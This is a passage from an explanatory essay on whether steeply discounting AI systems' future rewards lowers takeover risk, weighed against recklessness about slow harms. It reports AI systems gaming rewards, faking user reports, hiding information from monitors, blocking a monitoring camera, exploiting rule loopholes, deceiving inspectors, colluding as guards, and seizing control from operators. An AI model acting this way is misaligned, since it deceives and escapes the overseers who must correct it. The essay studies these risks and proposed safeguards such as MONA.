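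How far ahead a robot needs to look depends on how fast things can go wrong and how fast it can respond. The four-legged robot needed to look about half a second ahead. Even an AI with a half-life of one second, the shortest proposed earlier, would give a fall half a second away 71% of its full weight. These experiments therefore don't show whether five steps, or fifty, would be enough to prevent a harm that takes months to develop. The engineers also specified in advance what counted as an accident, which is much harder to do for damage to an institution or an ecosystem.

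### Seeing a harm and giving it weight

Most of these experiments vary how far ahead an agent predicts, not how much weight it gives to what it foresees. As with the fishery planners, better prediction would not make up for a low discount factor. The two can also affect safety in opposite ways, since a medium look-ahead was often the safest, whereas medium discount factors were the dangerous ones in the earlier fork example.

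*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the discount factor, γ, and counted violations. Its agent learned to balance a pole on a moving cart with γ at 0.98, 0.99 or 0.995, in ten runs for each value. The value of γ made no significant difference to the number of violations or the final reward.

This is weak evidence about steep discounting, because none of the three values is steep for the task. They correspond to half-lives of 34, 69 and 138 steps, and an unbalanced pole typically falls within a few dozen steps. Even the agent that discounted most steeply gave a fall 30 steps away more than half its full weight. A test of the safety proposals would need discount factors such as 0.5 and accidents that happen many half-lives after the action that causes them.

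Some evidence suggests that a planner with a short horizon can still avoid later harm if it gets separate information about long-term safety. In a simulated robot-arm task in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026), an ordinary planner became safer as its horizon grew, but a planner with a separate long-range safety value was about equally safe at every horizon. Discounting can also weaken such a value, which is why *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) advises setting the discount factor γ to 1 when an agent learns to predict violations in a task of limited length.

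### How patient language models appear to be

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) measured the patience of these systems with a questionnaire that psychologists use on people. It offers 27 choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger sum later. The answers give a discount rate k for a hyperbolic curve, on which a sum delayed by 1/k days is worth half as much as the same sum today.

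| Who answered | k | Days until a sum loses half its value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | 625 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 |
| People in a comparison group | 0.013 | 77 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 40 |

The models' rates were 5 to 8 times lower than the comparison group's. Rios-Sialer and colleagues give the range as 3 to 8 times, which includes the two Qwen models' answers in the role of a heroin user. That role raised their rates by about 60%, whereas heroin patients' actual rate is nearly double the comparison group's.

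In a second test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later sum in each of the 27 choices, up to 20 times the immediate one, and looked for the point at which each of two Qwen models switched its answer. The median discount rate was 0.018 for the smaller model and 0.057 for the larger one. Both are higher than the human rate from the standard questionnaire, so models that had looked unusually patient now looked impatient. The larger model switched on only 8 of the 27 choices.

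Asking the models to explain their reasoning first did not make their answers consistent. The smaller model preferred $31 today to $620 in a week, and its stated reason was that it could use the money immediately. In the role of a heroin user, it took $47 today over $924 in 160 days but chose to wait when the later amount was $925, and gave almost the same reasons both times. The larger model, in the same role, chose to receive $54 in 117 days rather than the same amount immediately, and described this as practice in controlling its impulses.

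It is unclear whether these models have a discount rate at all. They were also answering questions about money they would never receive, so their answers can't show what an AI with goals of its own would give up for a later reward. The questionnaire assumes a hyperbolic curve, so it can't show whether a model discounts exponentially, as the safety proposals require.

### Choices with a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether 30 models could take a time limit into account. Each model chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000 to $500,000) in ten years. Some versions of the question set a time limit of one, two or five years. Only the smaller sum would arrive within any of these limits, so a model that took the limit into account would choose it.

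Most of the small open-weight models failed the test. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which the paper examines most closely, chose the ten-year option about half the time, but this reflected the order of the options rather than a close choice between them. When the limit was two years, the model changed its answer every time the researchers swapped the order. The size of the later sum made almost no difference.

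Several large commercial models, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, did much better, choosing the smaller sum in 95% to 100% of cases. Some of these good scores may still reflect a simple rule. The Claude models took the earlier option at almost every limit under ten years and the later option at ten years. When the limit was 20 or 50 years, the smaller Claude models' answers depended on the order of the options. With no limit, Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose the later option when it was listed second, but only 23% of the time when it was listed first.

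The test is relevant to the proposal for an oracle that values nothing after a fixed date. Such an oracle would have to work out which of its options could produce something it values before the deadline, and many models couldn't do this even when the question stated every date. Passing the test shows that a model can apply a deadline it is given, but not that it cares about the deadline or would keep to it if breaking it brought some benefit.

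### Trying to change a model's patience

The easiest way to make a language model impatient would be to instruct it to be. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be either "future-oriented" or "present-oriented", then asked them to choose between small payments at different dates. They calculated a discount factor from the point where each model began to prefer the later payment. The factor could range from 0.62 to 0.95, so it would change by 0.33 between the two instructions if a model followed both completely.

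Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, came close to this. GPT-4o instead discounted more steeply when told to think of the future. Its answers to the same question varied widely, so some of this may have been chance. Other models, such as grok-3, gave the same answer every time.

The two successful models also became less patient when the prompt described a national disaster and more patient when it told them to act as a finance minister. This flexibility would be a weakness in a safety measure, because an AI made impatient by one sentence in its instructions might become patient again after reading another sentence during its work.

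All 12 models are old, and newer ones may follow such instructions more reliably. But the test could not have detected discounting as steep as the safety proposals call for. An AI with a half-life of one day would give a payment four weeks away about four billionths of its full weight, and this test could not distinguish it from a model with a discount factor of 0.62.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tried to change a model's patience by altering its internal activity. They found a pattern of activity in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that distinguished short-term from long-term answers, and they added or subtracted a multiple of this pattern while the model was running. At the best setting, the odds of a long-term answer rose about 3.4-fold, raising its probability from roughly 54% to 80%. In longer answers, the model wrote about dealing with emergencies when they pushed it towards the short term and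 about strategy when they pushed it towards the long term. A slightly stronger push made its writing worse.

Using the method for safety would mean pushing the model towards short-term answers. If that push changed the odds by the same factor, the model would still choose the long-term answer about a quarter of the time. An agent that truly discounted with a short half-life would almost never choose a reward a hundred half-lives away over an immediate one of similar size. The method changes how often the model gives short-term or long-term answers, but it does not come close to giving the model a discount rate.

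A simple classifier could tell short-term from long-term options with 99% accuracy from a model's internal activity, yet the deadlines did not affect the model's choices. Developers could therefore find what looks like a concept of the short term inside a model and still be wrong about how it would behave.

Developers who want an AI with a steep and stable discount rate therefore can't assume that they will get one by asking for it. The exact rate matters, since two readings of "35% an hour" led the AI to behave in opposite ways in the earlier paperclip test. An instruction can't set the rate that precisely if its effect depends on the model, the role it is playing or the order of the options. Training a model to discount might work better, but neither paper tested that.

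### Harm outside the task

None of these experiments tests what an AI with a narrow aim might do to people outside its task. Suppose developers test the hacking skills of an AI that cares only about its score. If it could learn how the scoring program works by breaking into another company's computers, it would have a reason to do so.

Such an attack would harm a company that had nothing to do with the test, even though the AI's only goal was a good score. Steep discounting would not remove this danger, because it limits only how long the AI will wait for a reward, not where it may act to get it.

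The attack also would not show that the AI discounted steeply. A perfectly patient AI that cared only about its score would have the same reason to study the scoring program, and would care just as little about the company. The discount rate would matter if the attack took time. If it took two days, an AI with a half-life of one second would have no interest in the result, but one with a half-life of one day would give it a quarter of its full weight, which might be enough to make the attack worthwhile.

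To find out whether impatience makes such attacks more or less likely, researchers would have to run the same test, properly contained, on agents that differed only in their discount rates.

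## Whether the exchange of risks is a good one

Without experiments comparing patient and impatient AIs, a small model can still show when a lower risk of takeover is worth the added recklessness, provided readers don't mistake its invented probabilities for estimates.

### Both risks on one scale

By the earlier arithmetic, a takeover prize 10³⁰ times as large as the alternative tempts an exponential discounter only if the prize arrives within about 100 half-lives. An expected harm a thousand times as large as the gain deters the same agent only if the harm arrives within about 10 half-lives. To resist the takeover and still avoid the harm, the AI needs a half-life shorter than a hundredth of the time a takeover takes and longer than a tenth of the harm's delay. Such a half-life exists only if the takeover takes more than ten times as long as the harm takes to arrive.

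Suppose a takeover needs two years and the harm from a careless act arrives after 30 days. Any half-life between three days and about a week would then rule out a takeover and still make the AI careful. If a more capable AI could take over in six months, ruling that out would require a half-life under 1.8 days, but making the AI careful would still require one over three days, so no half-life would do both.

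The factor of ten depends on how large the prize and the harm are, but only through their logarithms. In general, a safe half-life exists if

T/D > log₂ R / log₂ M,

where T is the time a takeover takes, D is the harm's delay, R is the prize as a multiple of the alternative, and M is the expected harm as a multiple of the gain. Raising M from a thousand to a billion lowers the required ratio of times from 10 to 3.3. Capping the AI's reward so that R is only a thousand lowers it to 1.

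Nobody knows these times, so the model uses ranges. Suppose a patient AI has a 10% chance of taking over, and the time it needs is between one day and 10,000 days (27 years). Each tenfold range is equally likely, so a takeover in 1 to 10 days is as likely as one in 1,000 to 10,000 days. An AI that ignored every delayed harm would have a 10% chance of causing an equally bad catastrophe through recklessness. The table adds the two risks for three ranges of harm delay, with delays distributed in the same way, and ignores the small chance that both catastrophes happen.

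| Half-life | Takeover risk alone | Total, harms within 2.4 hours | Total, harms after 2.4 hours to 10 days | Total, harms after 10 to 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 days | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 day | 5% | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| 2.4 hours | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| 14 minutes | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

If harms from recklessness arrive within hours, the total risk keeps falling as the half-life is shortened. If they take up to ten days, the total is lowest at a half-life of one day, and shortening it further adds more risk from recklessness than it removes from takeover. If they take from ten days to almost three years, shortening the half-life raises the total at first, and even the shortest half-life only replaces a 10% risk of takeover with a 10% risk of catastrophe from recklessness.

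The sizes of the two risks matter as much as the timing. Each tenfold cut in the half-life lowers takeover risk by 2.5 percentage points and, within the range of harm delays, raises the risk from recklessness by 5 points. If the chance of a reckless catastrophe were below 5% instead of 10%, the total risk would fall at every step in all three columns. But if every takeover took less than 2.4 hours, the takeover risk would stay at 10% in every row, and a shorter half-life could only increase the total.

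### The AI's motives

The table applies to an AI that would mind the harm if it came soon enough. If the AI doesn't care about people, steep discounting reduces the takeover risk without making the AI much more reckless. An AI with good values doesn't want to take over, so steep discounting only weakens its care for the future.

Suppose an AI's makers can't tell whether its motives are good or bad. If it is patient and has bad motives, it has a 50% chance of taking over, which steep discounting would prevent. If it has good motives, steep discounting would give it a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by neglect. Under these assumptions, steep discounting lowers the total risk if the chance of bad motives is more than one in eleven.

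The exchange gets worse as bad motives become less likely, which gives some support to the plan of starting with a very short half-life and lengthening it as trust grows. But that trust has to be based on something other than the AI's good conduct at the short half-life, because the example of the two branches showed that such conduct may not last when the half-life is longer.

### The case for preferring accidents

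An impatient AI that damages something for a quick gain, unlike a patient schemer, has no plan to protect and no reason to hide evidence that will surface only beyond its horizon. Its faults are more likely to show in ordinary work while it is still fairly weak, when people can correct them. People would have no chance to correct anything after a successful takeover.

In one forum exchange about short-sighted AI, a commenter objected that such an AI is still misaligned, giving as examples news feeds full of clickbait, self-driving cars that turn themselves off half a second before a crash, and chatbots that tell people what they want to hear. The commenter pictured a world full of buggy AI, where none of the bugs is bad enough to destroy it. In that world, engineers have patched the cars until they usually work, but on certain Tuesdays the cars drift into the right-hand lane and nobody knows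 why.

Another commenter answered that humans could survive in such a world, because these dangers are usually no worse than the ones we already face, and that the cars might still be much safer than human drivers. The first commenter agreed that it wasn't a particularly bad world and had only meant that short-sightedness doesn't make an AI aligned.

The answer is reasonable for the examples given. A car crash is local and immediate, and engineers can count crashes and compare the number with human drivers' record. People would get much less early warning of slower harms, such as the effect of a chatbot's flattery on its users' judgement.

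An impatient AI can also be dishonest over short periods. On AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety research, David Lindner describes a training scheme meant to stop an AI from carrying out multi-step tricks, such as tampering with its reward signal to make later rewards easier to get. He says the AI may still use bad means to win approval within a single step. Similarly, an AI with a half-life of one day has good reason to deceive an inspector who arrives this afternoon, and it cares little whether anyone discovers the deception after the first week or two.

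### The case against

A society can learn from accidents only if it survives them. If one serious accident in twenty is beyond recovery, a society has a 36% chance of getting through twenty of them. An act that takes a moment can also have global and permanent effects. An AI rewarded for each quick answer might publish the design of a dangerous virus, and nobody could withdraw it, however soon they noticed.

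Running many copies of the AI makes this worse. When a human manager neglects next month, colleagues with longer horizons can make up for it, but copies of one AI share a discount rate, so they all neglect the same things. Suppose 10,000 copies each make one harmful choice a day and the damage takes 30 days to appear. They will have made 300,000 such choices by the time people see the first damage. Patient copies can also all make the same mistake, but they would have more reason to check the consequences first.

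People may also come to depend on systems that give no weight to harm beyond their planning horizon. If an AI writes the maintenance reports, plans the budget and ranks the day's problems, its overseers rely on information that focuses on the near future. They may stop keeping the records and skilled staff they would need to spot a slow problem themselves.

### Whether short-sighted systems would be good enough

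Steep discounting protects nobody if developers abandon it for something more useful. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman make the optimistic case that developers won't have to, because AIs with only short-term goals will be competitive as well as safer.

They accept that someone may build a powerful AI with long-term goals. But they argue that humans would not lose control unless only AIs with long-term goals were powerful in several key domains. Otherwise, people could defend themselves with the help of short-term AIs. In a thought experiment, they compare a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers to a firm run entirely by AI, and they doubt that the second would have much of an advantage.

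One of their reasons is that the world, like the weather, becomes unpredictable beyond a certain point in the future, so extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-range strategy. Another is that AIs are hard to train on long tasks, because if every step may lead to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 5% chance of a dead end at each step, only about 0.6% of attempts at a 100-step task reach the reward.

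Barak and Edelman also doubt that short-term training would reliably produce long-term goals. They ask why GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word, didn't learn to repeat "blah" forever. The first few repetitions would be poor predictions, but after about ten the next "blah" would be almost certain, so a model with the goal of maximizing its total score might repeat the word despite the early losses. GPT-3 doesn't do this because it was trained to make one prediction at a time, on text that humans had written.

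They define short-term goals much more broadly than the discounting proposals do. Winning a chess game and designing a bridge are both short-term, because only goals on the scale of world domination count as long-term. They note that a bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test its stability before anyone builds it. An AI that designs to pass such a test takes late harm into account, whereas one that discounts with a half-life of a day gives practically no weight to whether the bridge stands next year. Their essay is therefore better evidence for giving AIs limited tasks with good tests than for making them discount steeply.

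Barak and Edelman's argument dates from 2022, before AI agents began to carry out long tasks on their own. Its weakest evidence, as Edelman later conceded, is a comparison of Swedish men's scores on an army entrance test. Heads of large companies had scored lower than doctors. Barak and Edelman took this as a sign that long-term decisions depend less on intelligence.

### Christiano's reply

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed with much of the essay when it appeared on LessWrong. He thought AIs would probably have their greatest advantage in short, well-defined decisions. He also thought that deliberately focusing on narrow systems could significantly delay the point at which misaligned AI becomes fatal, though not indefinitely. He mainly disagreed about whether the systems would stay short-sighted.

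He imagines a company that trains an AI to write code and scores it by what users report in the first hour after release. This selects for good code, but also for code that hides trouble, alters logs or fakes user reports. Weeks later the company discovers the tampering, labels those cases as bad and trains on them. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that people will catch later. In the second case, the company's attempt to fix the problem has given the AI a long-term goal.

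Developers can select for AIs with long-term goals even without training on the bad cases. Christiano supposes that 5% of AIs have long-term goals and that the other 95% keep taking short-term chances to tamper. The company selects the 5% by rejecting the AIs that misbehave. If each round of checks removed half of the short-sighted AIs and none of the others, the share with long-term goals would rise to about 63% after five rounds. Christiano put the chance that such tampering becomes a significant problem at very roughly 40% if developers kept using much the same techniques.

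A company could use late discoveries only to judge its AI, not to train it. But it would then give up information that would make the AI better at long-range planning, which many customers want.

Edelman, posting as benedelman, objected that this story requires people to ignore the danger Christiano describes. The AIs would have to hide their tampering almost perfectly, or competition would have to force companies to accept it. He expected some of the damage to come to light and alarm people. He also thought much depended on who would be harmed. He suspected that a misaligned AI is more like a bad employee or careless accounting, which companies already try to avoid, than like carbon emissions, which harm others.

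Another commenter expected society to bear most of the harm, because making an AI look safe would be much easier than making it safe. Each company would have a reason to make the visible problem go away, much as doctors overuse antibiotics. Christiano took a position between the two, thinking that tampering would hurt profits somewhat, but that companies could quickly train away any fault common enough to cost them money while leaving its cause in place.

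### Relying on AIs to contain other AIs

Barak and Edelman suggest that short-term AIs could monitor other AIs and protect computer systems against them. Christiano replied that they greatly underestimated how hard it is to prevent or deter bad behaviour by AIs. If AIs became better than humans at short tasks, people would need AI help to contain other AIs, and the AIs helping them might join the ones they were supposed to stop. Human deterrence works between people who share an interest in avoiding ruin. Christiano pictures a society in which vast numbers of AIs do almost all the work and care nothing for human welfare, and humans must still arrange things so that humans do well.

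Edelman asked whether the guards in this argument had long-term goals, and Christiano said yes. His objection is therefore much weaker against impatient guards, since they would gain little from a slow conspiracy. But they would also have little reason to look for slow attacks, and an immediate reward could win them over.

Barak conceded that deterrence is "very problematic" but still had hope for prevention, because AI that improves hacking also improves defences against it. Christiano agreed that defenders might win in computer security even against much more capable attackers. He worried about other targets that are harder to protect, but accepted that the plan could at least delay trouble. Edelman was more hopeful about deterrence, if the AI isn't much more capable than the humans and AIs opposing it. Even then, an impatient AI would be hard to deter, as described earlier.

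By the end, Christiano and Edelman disagreed less than their opening positions suggest. Christiano put the risk from AI takeover at around 10–20%, and Edelman agreed that the essay should change people's estimates of how likely catastrophe is but does not rule it out.

### Pressure to lengthen the horizon

A third commenter pointed out that any company interested only in profit would already build AIs with the longest-term goals they can currently handle. If that limit rises every year, such a policy provides no safety. Almost everyone might switch to long-term AIs even if their advantage were only equivalent to having 50% more computing power. Barak answered that long-range training might become so expensive, and bring so little extra benefit, that the most economical horizon would stay well short of what a takeover requires.

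Carlsmith distinguishes two ways developers can lengthen an AI's horizon. They can train it on long episodes, or use short episodes to create a model that optimises over long periods. He thinks that episode length and deliberate training for long tasks both affect the chance that an AI ends up with the kind of goals scheming requires. A developer who trained a steep discounter to run a year-long project would be working against the safety measure.

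This pressure may not restore a safe level of patience. In the right-hand column of the table, lengthening an AI's half-life from 14 minutes to a day raises the total risk from 10% to 15%. The AI becomes patient enough to find some takeovers attractive but still ignores harms that take more than ten days to occur.

### Capability, authority and the speed of noticing harm

Greater capability makes the exchange worse. If a more capable AI could carry out every takeover ten times as fast, the lowest total in the middle column would rise from 5% to 7.5%. In the right-hand column, every half-life in the table shorter than 100 days would leave people in more danger than the patient AI would. Greater capability would probably also increase the damage a careless act can do, which the table holds fixed.

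Human review can make the exchange better. Suppose reviewers stop 80% of reckless acts but only 20% of takeovers, because an AI planning a takeover works hard to mislead them. The two risks then start at 8% for takeover and 2% for recklessness, and the right-hand column becomes 8%, 7%, 6%, 4% and 2%. Shortening the half-life now helps at every step. If reviewers caught both equally often, all the totals would fall but the best half-life would stay the same, so the benefit depends on recklessness being easier to catch. The reviewers also have to look further ahead than the AI does, and the AI must not act so fast that they approve its work without reading it.

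People can limit harm if they notice it early. The 10,000 copies that made 300,000 bad choices in 30 days would have made only 10,000 bad choices if people had noticed the damage within a day and been able to stop all the copies at once. People are least likely to get early warning of risks that build up slowly.

A steep discount rate is therefore a much better choice for an AI that writes code people can test and undo than for one that decides how much industrial waste may seep into the groundwater. The second AI could work quickly and openly for years before anyone noticed the contamination.

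## Designs that keep a short horizon but still guard against late harm

An AI that manages industrial waste could have a short horizon and still protect the groundwater if a safeguard that didn't rely on its own concern for the future made it do so. The safeguard would need to address three things that steep discounting leads the AI to underweight: risks that build up slowly, the lasting effects of irreversible acts, and precautions whose benefits come late.

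### Letting people supply the foresight

An AI that looks only one step ahead can still avoid late harm if the reward for that step includes someone's judgement of the later effects. An overseer rates each possible action, and the AI picks the highest-rated one. Dumping solvent, for example, gets a bad rating today even if nobody will notice it in the water for ten years. Researchers call such an AI an approval-directed agent.

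If the ratings were perfect, this AI would behave exactly like a patient AI with good values, but nobody can produce perfect ratings without already having such an AI. The approach is useful where people's rough ratings are more trustworthy than an AI's long-range plans. A small error in a reward can grow into a large one when an AI plans far ahead to maximise it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Lindner, a co-author, described this scheme on AXRP. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action for rewards at later steps. MONA credits it only for the reward at its own step plus the overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. An action that prepares a trick therefore gets no credit when the trick succeeds later. The overseer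 doesn't have to recognise the trick, as long as the preparation doesn't look valuable in itself.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, so it could earn an easy reward by writing weak tests. In another, a model prepared a loan application and then decided on it, and could hide information in the first step for use in the second. In the third, an agent in a simple grid world could block the camera that monitored it. Ordinary training produced these behaviors and MONA prevented them. The team later found that a model would hide information in the loan task even when training did not pressure it to evade a monitor, and suspected that ordinary safety training was the cause.

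These tasks are short, so they don't show how well an overseer can forecast harm that takes years. But a rough forecast can be enough. Suppose an action gains 1 now and causes an expected loss of 1,000 in 30 days. An AI with a half-life of one day discounts the loss to about one millionth, so it goes ahead. An overseer who underestimates the loss a hundredfold still subtracts 10 from the reward, so the AI holds back. If the overseer never thinks of the harm, they subtract nothing and the AI goes ahead.

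Approval can fill all three gaps, but only as far as the overseer can foresee the consequences of what the AI does. Irreversible acts are the easiest case, because people can often recognise them in advance. An overseer can also reward an AI on the same day it orders a spare part. Slow risks are the hardest, because a single act may add too little danger for anyone to notice.

The method makes the AI less capable, because the AI has no reason to learn an effective long-term strategy that its overseer can't understand. It also doesn't prevent the single-step cheating that Lindner described. *MONA* presents this as easier to deal with than tricks that take several steps, but that depends on how long a step is. If the overseer rates a week's work at a time, the AI can fit some elaborate tricks into a single step.

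As with short training episodes, the AI's goals can also differ from what it was trained for. To predict which actions people will approve of, a model may have to learn to plan ahead itself, and it could then have a longer horizon than its makers intended.

### Discounting rewards but not harms

Another approach is to score rewards and harms separately and discount only the rewards. The agent in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* has one score for the rewards it expects and another for the rules it expects to break. It discards every action that doesn't have the best violation score, then chooses the most rewarding action that remains.

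The thesis gives the example of a taxi picking up a customer. Stopping on the road is worth 100 but breaks a rule. Driving to a nearby parking place is worth 80 at 70 km/h, 60 at 50 km/h and 40 at 30 km/h, and the speed limit is 50 km/h. The taxi drives to the parking place at 50 km/h because that is the most valuable option that breaks no rule.

This agent will not accept an extra violation in exchange for any amount of reward. In principle, that remains true even if it discounts violations steeply, because a violation discounted to a billionth of its original weight still outranks any reward. But the agent learns its scores from experience and is unlikely to distinguish a billionth from zero.

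A more flexible version of the agent ignores small differences in the violation score, which makes the discount factor matter much more. Suppose it tolerates a difference of 0.3. With γ = 0.99, it will ignore a guaranteed violation 120 or more steps away, and with γ = 0.5 it will ignore one only two steps away. With γ = 1, which the thesis recommends for violations in tasks of limited length, the agent accepts up to 30 percentage points more risk of a violation, no matter when the violation would happen.

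The published taxi experiments used a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and runs of at most 60 steps, so even a violation at step 60 kept about 55% of its weight. In the basic task, the stricter agent learned to avoid violations and earned 77 of a possible 79 points.

In another version of the task, the agent found a loophole. The rules allowed a taxi with a passenger to speed in the evening, when it was running late, and waiting for a passenger carried no penalty. The agent waited until evening and then drove fast. It broke no rule but defeated the purpose of the speed limit. Removing the discount on violations would not prevent this, because the score counts only what the rules forbid.

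### The worst moment instead of the total

An undiscounted total of harms may be infinite if the task never ends. Engineers can avoid this by judging a plan by its worst moment. Let g measure how far a system is from an accident, with a negative number meaning that the accident has happened. The safety value V of a state is the lowest g that the system will ever reach from there, so

V = min{g, V′},

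where V′ is the safety value of the next state.

A learning algorithm can't rely on this equation alone, because it may have many solutions. For a robot that stands still forever with g = 1, the equation becomes V = min{1, V}, which is true of every number up to 1. Fisac and colleagues solved the problem in 2019 by adding a discount factor:

V = (1−γ)g + γ·min{g, V′}.

For the motionless robot, the only solution is now V = 1. As γ approaches 1, V approaches the true worst margin, and the set of states with V ≥ 0 approaches the set of states that are actually safe.

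With a lower γ, the safety value can be positive even when an accident is coming. Suppose the margin stays at m until an accident k steps from now, when it falls to −d and stays there. The equation gives V = m − (m+d)γ^k, which is negative only if the accident is less than log₂(1 + d/m) half-lives away. The table shows how many steps away an accident can be and still make V negative.

| Discount factor | Accident as severe as the present margin is wide (d = m) | Accident a thousand times as severe |
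|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 step | 10 steps |
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 66 steps |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 687 steps |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 6,905 steps |

A steeply discounted safety value, like a steeply discounted reward, gives almost no weight to late accidents. Engineers usually raise the discount factor γ towards 1 during training, but this makes learning less stable.

*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a learning method with separate settings for accuracy and stability. Each update looks ahead a random number of steps and uses the worst safety margin it finds. One setting, λ, controls the average look-ahead, and another controls how often the update also relies on the current estimate of what comes afterwards. Learning can stay stable as λ approaches 1 and the safety value becomes exact. With an average look-ahead of about 100 steps, the method predicted falls and collisions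 of humanoid robots better than one-step methods, in simulation and on real machines.

To judge these predictions, Chen and colleagues assumed that a robot safe at the end of a recording would stay safe. That is reasonable for a robot that has regained its balance, but making the same assumption about pollution would mean ignoring any harm that appeared after the recording ended.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026), which Fisac also co-wrote, combines safety and reward in one score. It caps the value of the task at the safety value, so a plan gains nothing from rewards above that cap. In simulated control tasks, its agents committed almost no violations, even under disturbances designed to cause trouble. However, the same γ discounts both rewards and safety, so anyone who wanted to discount only the rewards steeply would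 have to discount the two separately.

Whether a worst-moment score covers slow risks depends on what g measures. If g measures the concentration of solvent in the groundwater, a slow build-up will eventually push it below zero. But if g measures only today's discharge, a thousand small discharges will score as well as one. With a suitable g and γ close to 1, the score can also give an AI reason to avoid irreversible damage and to check a valve months before it would fail.

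### Preventing harm and not causing it

An AI that gives full weight to all future harm has a long-term goal again. Suppose the waste-managing AI wants as little contamination as possible over the next thousand years. Its owners might relax their standards or replace it with a more careless system, and controlling them would help it prevent both. If it also ranks avoiding harm above reward, it would give up any amount of reward for that control.

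*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives the extreme example of an AI that cares only about human welfare, is strongly averse to risk, and so might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of an even worse fate.

A narrower rule would forbid the AI to cause harm but give it no duty to prevent harm by others. The AI would have no reason to seize the plant from careless owners. But the rule has to apply to each act separately. The taxi agent counts only its own violations, but it includes future ones in the total, so it would break one rule today to avoid breaking two next week. An agent like this might disable its operators if it expected them to make it break several rules later.

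The narrower rule also needs a definition of causing harm. One possible definition is that an act causes harm if it makes the harm more likely than doing nothing would. By that definition, leaving a valve unchecked causes no harm, so the rule gives the AI no reason to take precautions. Comparing the AI with a careful human operator would solve this, but then someone has to decide what a careful operator would do in each situation.

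Small contributions are hard to handle under either definition. If the rule allows small increases in a hazard, they can add up to a large one. If it allows no increase, the AI can hardly act, because almost anything it does makes some distant harm slightly more likely. It is also unclear what the AI has caused when it publishes a weapon design and somebody else builds the weapon. Courts settle such questions case by case, with hindsight that an AI choosing its next action doesn't have.

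No design seems to resolve this dilemma fully. A rule against causing specific harms, with a cap on their total, probably gives an AI less reason to seek power than a goal of minimising harm. The rule would work best against irreversible acts. It would cover slow risks only if someone can estimate how much each action adds to them, and it would require late precautions only if failing to take them counts as causing harm.

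### Making the AI averse to risk

Developers could also give up steep discounting and restrain the AI in another way. *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs so that each extra dollar, or other unit of resources, counts for less than the one before. Its suggested utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments, and α sets the degree of risk aversion. Utility never exceeds 1, so even control of the universe is worth only slightly more than a few hundred dollars when α is 0.01.

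Suppose this AI thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of success and that it would get nothing if the takeover failed. People offer it x dollars to cooperate, and it thinks there is a 51% chance they will pay. It prefers to cooperate if 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5, so $394 is enough. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is worth about as much as a wage of 10 cents a day.

Because this AI can be patient, people can also pay it for results that appear late. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests delaying payment until people can judge the work. In the example, a five-year delay raises the offer only from $394 to $633. A company could likewise wait to pay the AI for an inspection until it knew whether the valve had held. The AI would then have a reason to take precautions against late harm, and to avoid slow or irreversible damage that people could later trace to it.

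This design would not work with steep discounting. For an AI with a half-life of one day, a wage with a present value of $394 would have to pay about $273 a day, and no realistic payment due in five years would be large enough to matter. Developers therefore have to choose between an AI that ignores late payments and one they can influence with them.

The AI will still rebel if it thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to pay it. It also has no reason to avoid harm that nobody will ever discover, unless it cares about the harm itself.

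Too much risk aversion produces something like recklessness. Suppose the AI can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of cooperating for the 51% chance of $394. It cooperates if its risk aversion, α, is 0.01, but steals if α is above about 0.07. Reducing α makes theft less tempting, but it also makes cooperation more expensive to buy. At α = 0.000001, the AI in the first example needs an offer of about $3.94 million to cooperate.

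A risk-averse AI that cares about people's welfare may be too cautious to follow useful instructions. *Risk-Averse AIs* finds that paying the AI can partly offset this caution, because it could spend the money on making a catastrophe less severe. If it is 90% sure that it could still receive and spend its pay in a catastrophe, it will follow an instruction that makes catastrophe up to about ten times as likely. Payment therefore makes the AI more obedient but not necessarily safer, since the instruction may be a mistake. The paper advises developers not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare, and to aim for AIs that follow instructions within set rules.

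Nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so risk aversion learned from much smaller gambles has to carry over to them. *Risk-Averse AIs* reports initial experiments in which language models' risk aversion carried over substantially, though imperfectly, from low stakes to astronomically high ones.

### Making the AI indifferent to how long it runs

An AI could care about the long term and still have no reason to resist shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures in which the shutdown button is pressed at the same time. If shutdown comes on Tuesday either way, such an agent prefers making $5 before then to making $3. But it has no preference between a shutdown on Tuesday and one on Friday, however much it would make before each.

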